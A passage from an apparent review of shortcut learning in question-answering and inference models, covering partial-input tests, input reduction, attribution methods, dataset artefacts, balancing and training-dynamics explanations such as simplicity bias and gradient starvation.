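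They also looked for a shortcut of this kind in the original SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise, which reduced its errors by 15% ((74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1)). In one example, the hypothesis was that a boy is crying and the extra noun was "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to smile.

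Feng and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the extra noun as useless to a person. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The noun gives some real evidence there, so part of the 15% may be legitimate.

A partial-input model can also fail because it never got to learn the pattern. Brown and colleagues' untrained language model failed on VSI-Bench for this reason. They add that a model trained on separate data can miss patterns found only in the test set.

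Using partial-input models to choose the questions doesn't guarantee a dataset free of shortcuts either. SWAG is a dataset about how a described situation continues. Its creators selected wrong answers that fooled a set of partial-input and other simple models, but BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues warn that this method may produce questions that are only hard enough to defeat the models used in the selection.

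### The same answer to a mangled question

Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from the questions, and a VQA model kept more than half of its accuracy. Inferring that the model never used the other words assumes that it treats a mangled question much like an ordinary one.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, examined the same VQA network, along with one model each for SQuAD and SNLI. They shortened each input as far as possible without changing the model's answer. The importance of word *i* is

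*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*),

where *f* is the probability the model gives its original answer *y*. Their procedure estimates this from gradients, deletes a word of low importance and repeats until it can't shorten the input further without changing the answer. On average, 2.3 words remained of each SQuAD or VQA question and 1.5 of each SNLI hypothesis.

For example, the SQuAD model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was shortened to just "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could no longer answer most of the shortened questions. Their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6% to 31.7%, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

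The models' accuracy stayed the same by design, because the procedure rejects any deletion that changes a model's answer. The results show that models give the same answers to some very short versions of the questions, but not that their answers would stay the same after arbitrary deletions.

These tests also don't show that the deleted words had no influence on the original answer. The VQA network answered "yellow" to both "What color is the flower?" and "flower?", with almost equal confidence. Yet "color" was the word Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked highest for this network. Perhaps either "color" or "flower" was enough to produce "yellow" for this photograph. Deleting one would then change little, even if the network used both when they were present.

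A more general problem is that training rewards good answers to ordinary questions and places little constraint on the answer to the one-word question "did". Two networks could answer ordinary questions identically and respond to "did" completely differently. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the same cause, since ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be less certain about nonsense.

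Further training the SQuAD model to be uncertain about shortened questions raised the average length to which a question could be reduced from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The model's F1 on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%. A model's behaviour on shortened questions can therefore change a lot while its performance on ordinary ones stays nearly the same, although the extra training may also have altered how the model uses ordinary questions.

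A fall in accuracy after deleting a word is also ambiguous. The model may have needed the word, or the unfamiliar wording may have caused the errors. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues reject testing a model on partial inputs when it was trained on whole ones.

A better test is to ask another ordinary question that has a different answer. One SQuAD passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. Feng and colleagues deleted "Broncos" from a question about where the Broncos practised, and the model still answered "Stanford University". Asking where the Panthers practised would show more clearly whether the model uses the team's name, because a model that ignores it would answer "Stanford University" again.

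By this standard, the table model's lower accuracy on rearranged tables is stronger evidence than its results with deleted words, because a table with reordered rows is still an ordinary table. The scrambled options that misled BERT show that it is vulnerable to such text, but they are weaker evidence of how it chooses among readable options.

### Low attribution

Attribution appears to make mangled questions unnecessary, because it scores the words of the original question. Mudrakarta and colleagues state that integrated gradients always gives some attribution to an input that influences the output. If so, a low score would mean little influence, and a score of zero would mean none.

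But Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which an input that affects the output gets zero credit. The output is the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, *x*₁ is the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. Yet reducing *x*₂ from 3 to 0.5 would halve the output.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is changed to (1, 0), the output still rises from 0 to 1, but *x*₁ no longer changes along the path, so *x*₂ gets all the credit.

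| Method and baseline | Attribution to *x*₁ | Attribution to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the first and last rows somewhat subjective. Their formal guarantee of a non-zero score is narrower than Mudrakarta and colleagues describe. It applies when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, but a question differs from an empty one in every word.

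Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions if the VQA model gave the same answer to an empty question, because attributions are uninformative in those cases. Their ranking of words therefore excludes the questions whose wording made the least difference to the answer.

Attributions can also change abruptly when the wording changes slightly. Feng and colleagues scored words by the effect of deleting each one, a simpler method than integrated gradients. In a question about which company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks, "advertisement" had the highest score and "QuickBooks" the lowest. After they deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" had the lowest score. This is a single example, but it shows that a word's score may hold only for one exact wording.

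Attributions are hard to check by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. Mudrakarta and colleagues checked attributions by changing words with high and low scores, which has the same problem. Attributions still help researchers decide what to test, but to establish that a model ignores a word, researchers need to change the word in a way that should change the answer.

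### Comparing the three designs

Whether a result is about the dataset or the model depends partly on whether the model was retrained for the test. The BERT model that Si and colleagues trained without passages is a different model from ordinary BERT, so its score mainly shows how well a model can do on the dataset without passages. They also used scrambled test questions to test a normally trained model, and those results are about the model itself. Agrawal and colleagues retrained every model on the re-split data, so their results are about both the data and the models, since they show what these kinds of network learn when the answers are unevenly distributed.

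Agrawal and colleagues also had less need to test people, since each question and photograph is the same as when people originally answered it.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Models retrained? | People tested? | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | The usual answers to each question type in training and testing | Yes | The original human answers still apply | Both |
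| Si and colleagues, scrambled test questions | Test passages and distractors | No | No, they assume people would still answer correctly | Mainly the model |
| Si and colleagues, incomplete training questions | Training passages and questions, which they removed or scrambled | Yes | No, they assume people could learn little from this data | Mainly the dataset |
| Mudrakarta and colleagues | Question wording, the order of table rows and sentences added to passages | No | No, they judged for themselves which phrases were empty | Mainly the model; row order also bears on the dataset |

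## How far do the datasets explain the shortcuts?

The datasets in the preceding sections all contain regularities their builders did not intend. One explanation of shortcuts is that models simply learn these regularities. The cause would then be how people collect questions and answers.

### Where the regularities come from

One source of shortcuts in VQA is what Goyal and colleagues call visual priming. The question writers could see the photograph, so it influenced both their questions and the answers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes spurious correlations in general this way, as the result of a factor that carries information about both the input and the label.

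Other regularities in VQA probably come from the photographs as much as from the question writers. *Yin and Yang* reports that giraffes in this collection usually stand in grass next to a tree, and that "white" is the answer to 23% of the questions beginning "What color are the". The answer to 39% of "How many" questions is "2".

SQuAD's question writers could see the passage, which made it easy to reuse its words. FastQA performed much better with an input marking the words shared by the question and passage, which shows how useful this overlap is. Some overlap would occur anyway, since a question about a church normally has to name it.

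In multiple-choice tests, the correct answer and the distractors are usually produced in different ways. *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) examines VCR, a dataset of questions about images. Each question has four full-sentence options, and numbered tags identify the people. One question asks what person 1 thinks of person 2's dress. The correct option repeats both tags and the word "dress", while one distractor is "She does not approve." The correct option shares the most tags with the question in 67.8% of cases. If tag overlap were unrelated to which option is correct, the figure would be about 25%, ignoring ties.

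Ye and Kovashka suggest that people repeat a question's key words when they answer in full sentences. A distractor that wasn't written as an answer to the same question is less likely to repeat them. This evidence concerns images, and the cues in text-based tests may differ. In RACE, for example, an exam writer may echo the passage in a distractor to catch careless students.

The regularities in Wikipedia tables existed before anyone wrote questions about them. Editors often sort a table by the quantity readers care about most, and a question writer may then ask about that quantity. Neural Programmer answered one such question, about gold medals, by taking the first row. Mudrakarta and colleagues note that another table model gained 7% in accuracy when its developers used altered tables during training.

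Newer datasets have similar problems when their builders follow a fixed rule. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, examined benchmarks that test whether vision-language models recognise unanswerable questions. They trained small classifiers to predict from the text alone, or the image alone, whether a question was answerable. A text-only classifier was 90% accurate on MM-UPD. The builders of TUBench had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and an image-only classifier identified these questions more than 99% of the time.

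On He and Chen's own benchmark, both classifiers scored about 48%, no better than guessing. But He and Chen had built the benchmark by discarding questions whose answerability a similar text-only classifier could predict, which partly explains the low text-only score.

The clearest sign that data collection methods matter comes from natural language inference. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that negation words correlate with contradictions in data written by online workers, but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

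### Competency problems

A list of regularities doesn't tell us which ones are faults. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if each feature, on its own, leaves all the labels equally likely:

P(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 1 / (number of labels).

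Here *y* is the label and *xᵢ* is a feature, usually the presence of a word. For yes/no questions, the probability of "yes" must be 50% whichever word we look at.

Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that the word is a useful clue if the only goal is to sort reviews into positive and negative. But a competent speaker knows that it can appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, and works out the meaning from the whole sentence. A test of that ability should therefore give no credit for noticing the word by itself.

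Gardner and colleagues then model how human bias breaks this condition. Suppose a person draws examples from a pool in which a word goes equally often with "yes" and "no". Whenever the word appears with "no", the person rejects the example with probability *r* and draws another. For every "yes" example with the word, 1 − *r* "no" examples remain, so

P(yes | word) = 1 / (1 + 1 − *r*) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

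They claim only that the outcome resembles what many human biases produce, not that people really work like this. In VQA, 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes". The formula then gives *r* = 0.98, as if the writers had skipped 98% of the questions with the answer "no".

The balanced pool is an idealisation. Most photographs don't contain a clock, so if people asked about clocks without seeing the photograph, the usual answer would be "no". Removing the visual priming would therefore replace one imbalance with the opposite one, and the result still wouldn't be a competency problem.

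### Testing a single word

A word can appear more often with one answer by chance, especially if it is rare. To rule this out, Gardner and colleagues calculate

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*),

where *n* is how often the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. A word counts as an artefact if *z* is too large to be a plausible accident. In SNLI, they tested about 28,000 words at a significance level of 1%. Because so many tests would produce false alarms, they divided that level by the number of words, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 4.96.

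Suppose writers of yes/no questions skip a third of the "no" questions containing the word "umbrella". The expected share of "yes" answers among questions with that word is 1 / (2 − 1/3), or 60%. The table shows the test's results if the observed share is exactly 60%.

| Questions with "umbrella" | "Yes" answers | *z* | Share of "yes" needed to count as an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.0 | 74.8% |
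| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 20.0 | 52.5% |

The bias is the same in each row, but the test detects it only in the larger samples. Collecting more questions in the same way leaves the share at 60% and only strengthens the evidence for the artefact. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, since these tend to cancel out, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as the one that comes from seeing the photograph.

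In SNLI, a very large number of words exceeded the threshold. Some, such as "nobody", almost always appeared with one label. Others were common words with much weaker associations, including "there" and "near" with entailment. The same test can be applied to question answering. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, many question words were associated with the answer "yes".

A statistically significant correlation can still be too small to matter. A word that appears 10,000 times with a "yes" share of 53% would count as an artefact, but always answering "yes" to those questions would be only three points more accurate than guessing. Gardner and colleagues therefore checked whether models respond to such words. They gave trained models a single word as the whole input and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. On SNLI, the models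 gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for the first group. On RTE, a far smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points for the entailment label. They acknowledge that a one-word input is very unnatural, so a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

Like a partial-input test, this test can miss shortcuts that rely on several parts of the input together, such as word matching in SQuAD or the shared tags in VCR.

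### Balancing combinations of words

If balancing single words isn't enough, dataset builders could also balance combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this has no natural stopping point. They illustrate this with a tiny dataset for judging whether a phrase is positive or negative.

| | Phrase | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
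| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each training word appears once with each label, so the training set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can get every training example right by memorising the word pairs. It would label "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" alone.

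Balancing word pairs as well would mean adding examples in which "very good" is negative, perhaps because of sarcasm. The same problem then arises with three-word combinations, and so on. If the builders balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, the words no longer give any information about the label, and a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough to learn from.

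This shows that dataset builders have to stop balancing at some point, but not that balancing only single words is useless. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. Their stronger evidence comes from the history of SWAG and HellaSwag, which both used models to filter out easy wrong answers. The first baselines scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSwag, but within a year or two larger models reached 86% and 93%. High scores alone don't show that those models used shortcuts, but a model later trained only on HellaSwag's answer options also did well, which shows that the filtering had left many shortcuts in that dataset.

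### Is "the sky is blue" a shortcut?

Suppose a VQA dataset asks "What color is the sky?" about 100 photographs, and the answer is "blue" for 85 of them. By Gardner and colleagues' standard, the link between "sky" and "blue" is spurious, and a proper test would have as many grey, orange, white and black skies as blue ones. For some questions, photographs with other answers may be impossible to find. Goyal and colleagues, for example, doubt that their collection has any image for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

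Schwartz and Stanovsky object that a model should learn what is usually true, because people leave much of the context unsaid. If a question asks who the US president is without giving a date, a system should name the current one, even though the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. Similarly, if a photograph is too dark to show the colour of the sky, "blue" would be right 85% of the time in the original dataset. A model trained on equal numbers of five colours would not learn to favour "blue" and would be right only about 20% of the time.

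They would rather a model declined to answer or asked for more information when it is unsure, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to fall back on. But a fallback is useful only when the evidence is weak, so this argument doesn't justify wrongly answering "blue" when the photograph clearly shows a sunset.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. Then "pizza" correlates with positive reviews, as "amazing" does. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. In causal terms, the label depends on "amazing" but is invariant to "pizza". The correlation with "pizza" is spurious and would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi, whereas the correlation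 with "amazing" would fail only if the word changed its meaning or people began to negate it much more often.

The condition of equal probabilities is strict. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and 10% of reviews of each kind use a negated phrase, such as "wasn't amazing" or "wasn't disappointing". Then 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones contain a positive adjective, so a review with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time. To lower this to 50% without changing the negative reviews, 90% of positive reviews would have to use phrases like "wasn't disappointing" instead of a positive adjective. People don't write that way, but few people would call ordinary English biased for that reason.

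Equal probabilities don't guarantee that a word is irrelevant either. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews negate their adjective, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that a spurious feature must correlate with the label, but that not every correlated feature is spurious, and that deciding which ones are spurious requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that the features people call spurious in language tasks often help determine the label.

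Eisenstein's criterion distinguishes two of the VQA regularities. Changing "Do you see a dog?" to "Is there a dog?" doesn't affect the answer for a given photograph, so the link between "Do you see a" and "yes" is spurious. Changing "What color is the sky?" to "What color is the grass?" normally does affect the answer, so the link between "sky" and "blue" isn't spurious. But always answering "blue" to questions about the sky's color is a shortcut, because it fails on photographs of sunsets. Models can therefore learn shortcuts from correlations that aren't spurious, and removing only the spurious ones would not prevent this.

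### What the data leave unexplained

Models that have never trained on a dataset can't have learned its particular regularities from it. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) distinguish statistical shortcuts, which depend on patterns across many examples, from semantic shortcuts, which are visible in a single example, as when a question's text is enough to answer it. They argue that vision-language models mainly use semantic shortcuts when tested without further training.

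The results for MMMU fit this view. Brown and colleagues traced most of GPT-4o's success without the images to pretraining, though the pretraining data may have included some of the benchmark's questions. The builders of such a benchmark may have written questions that don't need the image, but they didn't supply the knowledge a model uses to answer them.

The data also don't fully explain the behaviour of models trained on them. Training on VQA rewards a model more for recognising the sport in every photograph than for guessing "tennis", so the frequency of that answer doesn't by itself explain why a model learns to guess.

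Goyal and colleagues measured how much changing the training data helps. They trained one version of each model on the original questions and another on a similar number of questions with paired images, then tested both on the paired validation set.

| Training data | Question only | Hierarchical Co-attention | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.40 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Paired images, similar size | 41.47 | 51.88 | 56.08 |

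MCB's lead over the question-only network grew from 12.8 to 14.6 points. The training data affected how well the model used the image, but the improvement was small.

Datasets allow shortcuts partly because even a large one covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Gardner and colleagues point out that a random sample will contain almost no pairs of examples that differ in only one feature. The data therefore rarely include cases where changing one word changes the answer, so a rule that ignores the word may fit them as well as one that uses it. Which rule a model learns then depends on its design and training. Gardner and colleagues suggest that a learning method that favours simple rules will tend to produce one whose output changes less often.

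## How far does the way networks learn explain the shortcuts?

When several rules fit the training data, the training method affects which one a network learns. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. Another possible explanation for shortcuts is that gradient descent favours features that are easy to extract from the input, even when a harder feature predicts the answer just as well or better.

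### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if its best possible accuracy can be reached with fewer straight boundary pieces. Suppose a feature is a single number. If all the positive examples have values above zero and all the negative ones have values below it, one straight boundary separates them. If the examples instead form five bands that alternate between positive and negative, separating them takes four boundaries, so the feature is less simple.

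Researchers trained networks on inputs with 50 numerical features. Any one feature was enough to predict the answer perfectly, but one was simple, with a single boundary between answers, and the other 49 were more complex, with five bands each. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the answer. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

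In another test, a network could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. This bias therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. The frequency of a pattern in the data can't explain that loss.

This definition is hard to apply to question answering because there is no obvious way to count the straight pieces needed for the phrase "What color is the" or for the colour of a dog. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. For example, each image in one of Shah and colleagues' datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and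 image networks trained on these images used only the digit.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning one feature can slow or stop the learning of another. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

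A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with the score

*f* = *ae* + *bh*,

where a positive score means "yes". The easy feature *e* is 3 when the answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". The hard feature *h* is 1 or −1 in the same way. Both predict the answer perfectly, but the easy one has larger values. The margin *m* is how far the score points towards the correct answer, here 3*a* + *b*. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

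loss = log(1 + e^(−*m*)).

The gradient has size 3 / (1 + e^*m*) for *a* and 1 / (1 + e^*m*) for *b*. If both weights start at zero, *a* is always three times *b*, so the easy feature supplies nine tenths of the margin.

| Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Gradient for the hard feature | Hard feature's part of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.1 |
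| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.5 |

By the last row, the gradient for the hard feature is about 75 times smaller than at the start, so its weight barely changes. If a shifted test set reverses the easy feature, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In the example, raising the easy feature's values from 3 to 4 lowers the hard feature's contribution to a margin of 5 from 0.5 to 0.29. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and the sets of examples they apply to overlap slightly. The proof covers yes/no tasks and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

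In real datasets, the easy feature is usually wrong for some examples, and these keep the gradient for the hard feature from vanishing. Suppose the easy feature is right for a share *p* of the examples and the model has already learned the best weight for that feature alone. The gradient for a hard feature that is always right is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), compared with 0.5 at the start. For "Is there a clock", where 98% of the answers are "yes", the gradient is 0.039, or 8% of its initial size. For a pattern that holds 70% of the time, the gradient is 84% of its initial size. Starvation is therefore a more plausible explanation for near-perfect patterns than for weaker ones such as "tennis".

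One of the paper's experiments is less convincing than it looks. Networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour matched the label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and a network with no bias towards easy features would have used it too.

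A test with photographs of celebrities avoids this problem. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The network was right 94.61% of the time on average but only 40.35% for blond men, its worst group. Hair colour is visible in the photograph, so the network did not need the person's sex to identify it.

### Predictivity and availability

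According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), the "strength" of a feature in the theory of gradient starvation mixes predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the correct label, with availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

They built datasets in which they could change each property separately. Every example had two hidden numbers, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so no more often. A formula converted the two into an input of 100 numbers, and multiplying either feature by a larger factor made that feature more available.

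Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be sensible, since two clues may be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it.

This comparison separates the effect of learning from the effect of the data, because the best classifier uses each feature only as much as the data justify. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the networks were biased towards it even when it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and there was little of it in networks whose units compute only linear functions.

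Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for wide networks with one layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of *a* × μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's mean from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's. The rule predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much, and its derivation relies on several approximations.

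In an experiment with real images, a standard network was trained to recognise types of bird when the background also gave a clue. The network was much more sensitive to the background than the best classifier would have been. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

Availability is harder to separate from predictivity outside such constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the correct label. High measured availability may therefore partly reflect how well the feature predicts the answer.

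### More shortcut questions in training

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested the idea on span extraction. They made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD questions, one with a shortcut and one without.

In one dataset, the shortcut was to find the only phrase of the type the question asks for. For "When did Luther graduate?", the harder passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so a model can find the answer just by looking for a date. In the other dataset, the shortcut was word matching. The harder passage has only a reworded answer sentence, while the shortcut version also includes the original sentence, which shares many words with the question.

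They then varied the share of shortcut questions in training while keeping the topics and the size of the training set the same. BiDAF, one of the models that Jia and Liang had misled, had an F1 of 69% on the harder test questions of the first dataset when all its training questions were hard, and 55% when 90% of them had shortcuts. BERT also did worse on the harder questions as the share of shortcut questions rose.

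This drop has two possible causes. The shortcut questions may have made the model less likely to learn to recognise rewording, as gradient starvation predicts. But with 90% shortcut questions, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions were hard, so the model also had fewer hard questions to learn from. Training another model on those 630 questions alone would help to separate the two effects.

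The tests of learning speed are more direct. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when all of them had shortcuts, and after 350 when none did. It also reached 91% on the shortcut questions with only 96 units of its final layer available, but needed 384 to do as well on the questions without shortcuts.

When the training set contained both shortcut questions and harder ones, accuracy on the shortcut questions rose faster in the first few hundred steps. For BiDAF, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of test question then depended on their proportions in the training set. With 90% harder questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and fell to 24. With 90% shortcut questions, it stayed high, and accuracy on the harder questions hardly improved over the next 800 steps.

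Lai and colleagues suggest that the few unsolved questions provided too weak a training signal for the model to learn a harder skill. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not measure the gradients. Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with shortcuts, because even a model that read both passages properly could make more mistakes on the one with an extra date.

### Which shortcut does a model learn?

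To compare shortcuts, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that every shortcut under study could solve, so the training data favored none of them. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

One study compared three rules for span extraction: take the answer from the first sentence, take it from the sentence that best matches the question's words, or take the only phrase of the right type. On both span extraction datasets, SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models it tested did best on questions that only the first-sentence rule could solve. They also did better when either of the other rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

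For multiple-choice questions, one rule relied on the single word that best predicts whether an option is correct, which was "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor, a dataset of logical reasoning questions. The other rule chose the option with the largest share of words from the passage and question. The models relied more on shared words early in training but more on the single word by the end, so a model does not always end up relying most on the rule it learns first. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may already recognise shared words, whereas it takes hundreds of steps to learn that "and" is a useful clue.

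They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn. They trained a model on a growing part of a dataset in which only one rule worked, and at each stage recorded how well it predicted the answers in the next part:

*L* = sum of −log₂ P(correct answer).

The totals below are in thousands of bits. A lower total means the model needed less evidence to learn the task. Totals are comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size.

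| Dataset | The only shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Shared words | 4.16 | 3.55 |
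| ReClor | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut had the lowest total number of bits in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD. The difference was largest on RACE, where BERT needed an average of 0.17 bits for each of the 3,000 questions with the single-word rule and 1.39 with the shortcut based on shared words. Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question.

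Finally, Shinoda and colleagues added training questions on which a shortcut failed. BERT scored equally well on questions with and without the first-sentence shortcut when that shortcut failed on 70% of the training questions. The figure was 80% for the single-word shortcut and 90% for shared words. For word matching and answer types, BERT did better on the shortcut questions at almost every proportion. The researchers conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples. But equal scores are a questionable target for word matching, since a passage that repeats the question's words may be easier for any reader.

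The 70% figure fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT didn't favour the first sentence after training on all of SQuAD, where about two thirds of the answers are in other sentences. So a shortcut can be the easiest to learn and still have little effect if the data contain enough exceptions.

Neither study included questions about images. A similar experiment for VQA could vary the share of training questions with the usual answer and track accuracy on usual and unusual answers during training. Agrawal and colleagues' VQA-CP scores come from fully trained models, so they don't show which rule the models learned first. The scores do fit the idea of availability in one respect, because MCB lost less accuracy than SAN and had stronger image features, which should make the content of an image easier to extract.

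### A preference for large margins

In the earlier example with white and black objects, answering "white" gave better training accuracy than an imperfect colour detector. A shortcut like this is a reasonable response to the training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that better training accuracy can't fully explain shortcuts, because models also learn them when the intended feature is always right and the shortcut adds no information.

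They demonstrate this with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. Each input has 300 numbers:

- The stable feature is 1 or −1 and always equals the label.
- The shortcut is 10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in testing.
- The other 298 numbers are random noise.

The model could have classified every example correctly using only the stable feature. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% on the rest.

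They attribute this to the solution that this kind of training reaches. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using only the stable feature takes a weight of 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so a weight of only 0.1 produces the same margin and adds a hundredth as much to the sum of squared weights.

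The shortcut alone gets 10% of the training examples wrong, but the model can in effect memorise these exceptions by giving small weights to the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the combination of shortcut and noise beats the stable feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's values are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. A model that had to give every training example the same margin would use only the stable feature, so they propose loss functions that push the margins towards a common value.

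This account differs from gradient starvation because the final solution itself depends on the shortcut, whereas a long enough training run might help if the hard feature were merely slow to learn. Both accounts attribute the problem to cross-entropy loss and require a shortcut that is stronger than the intended feature. Puli and colleagues' factor of ten is a form of what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

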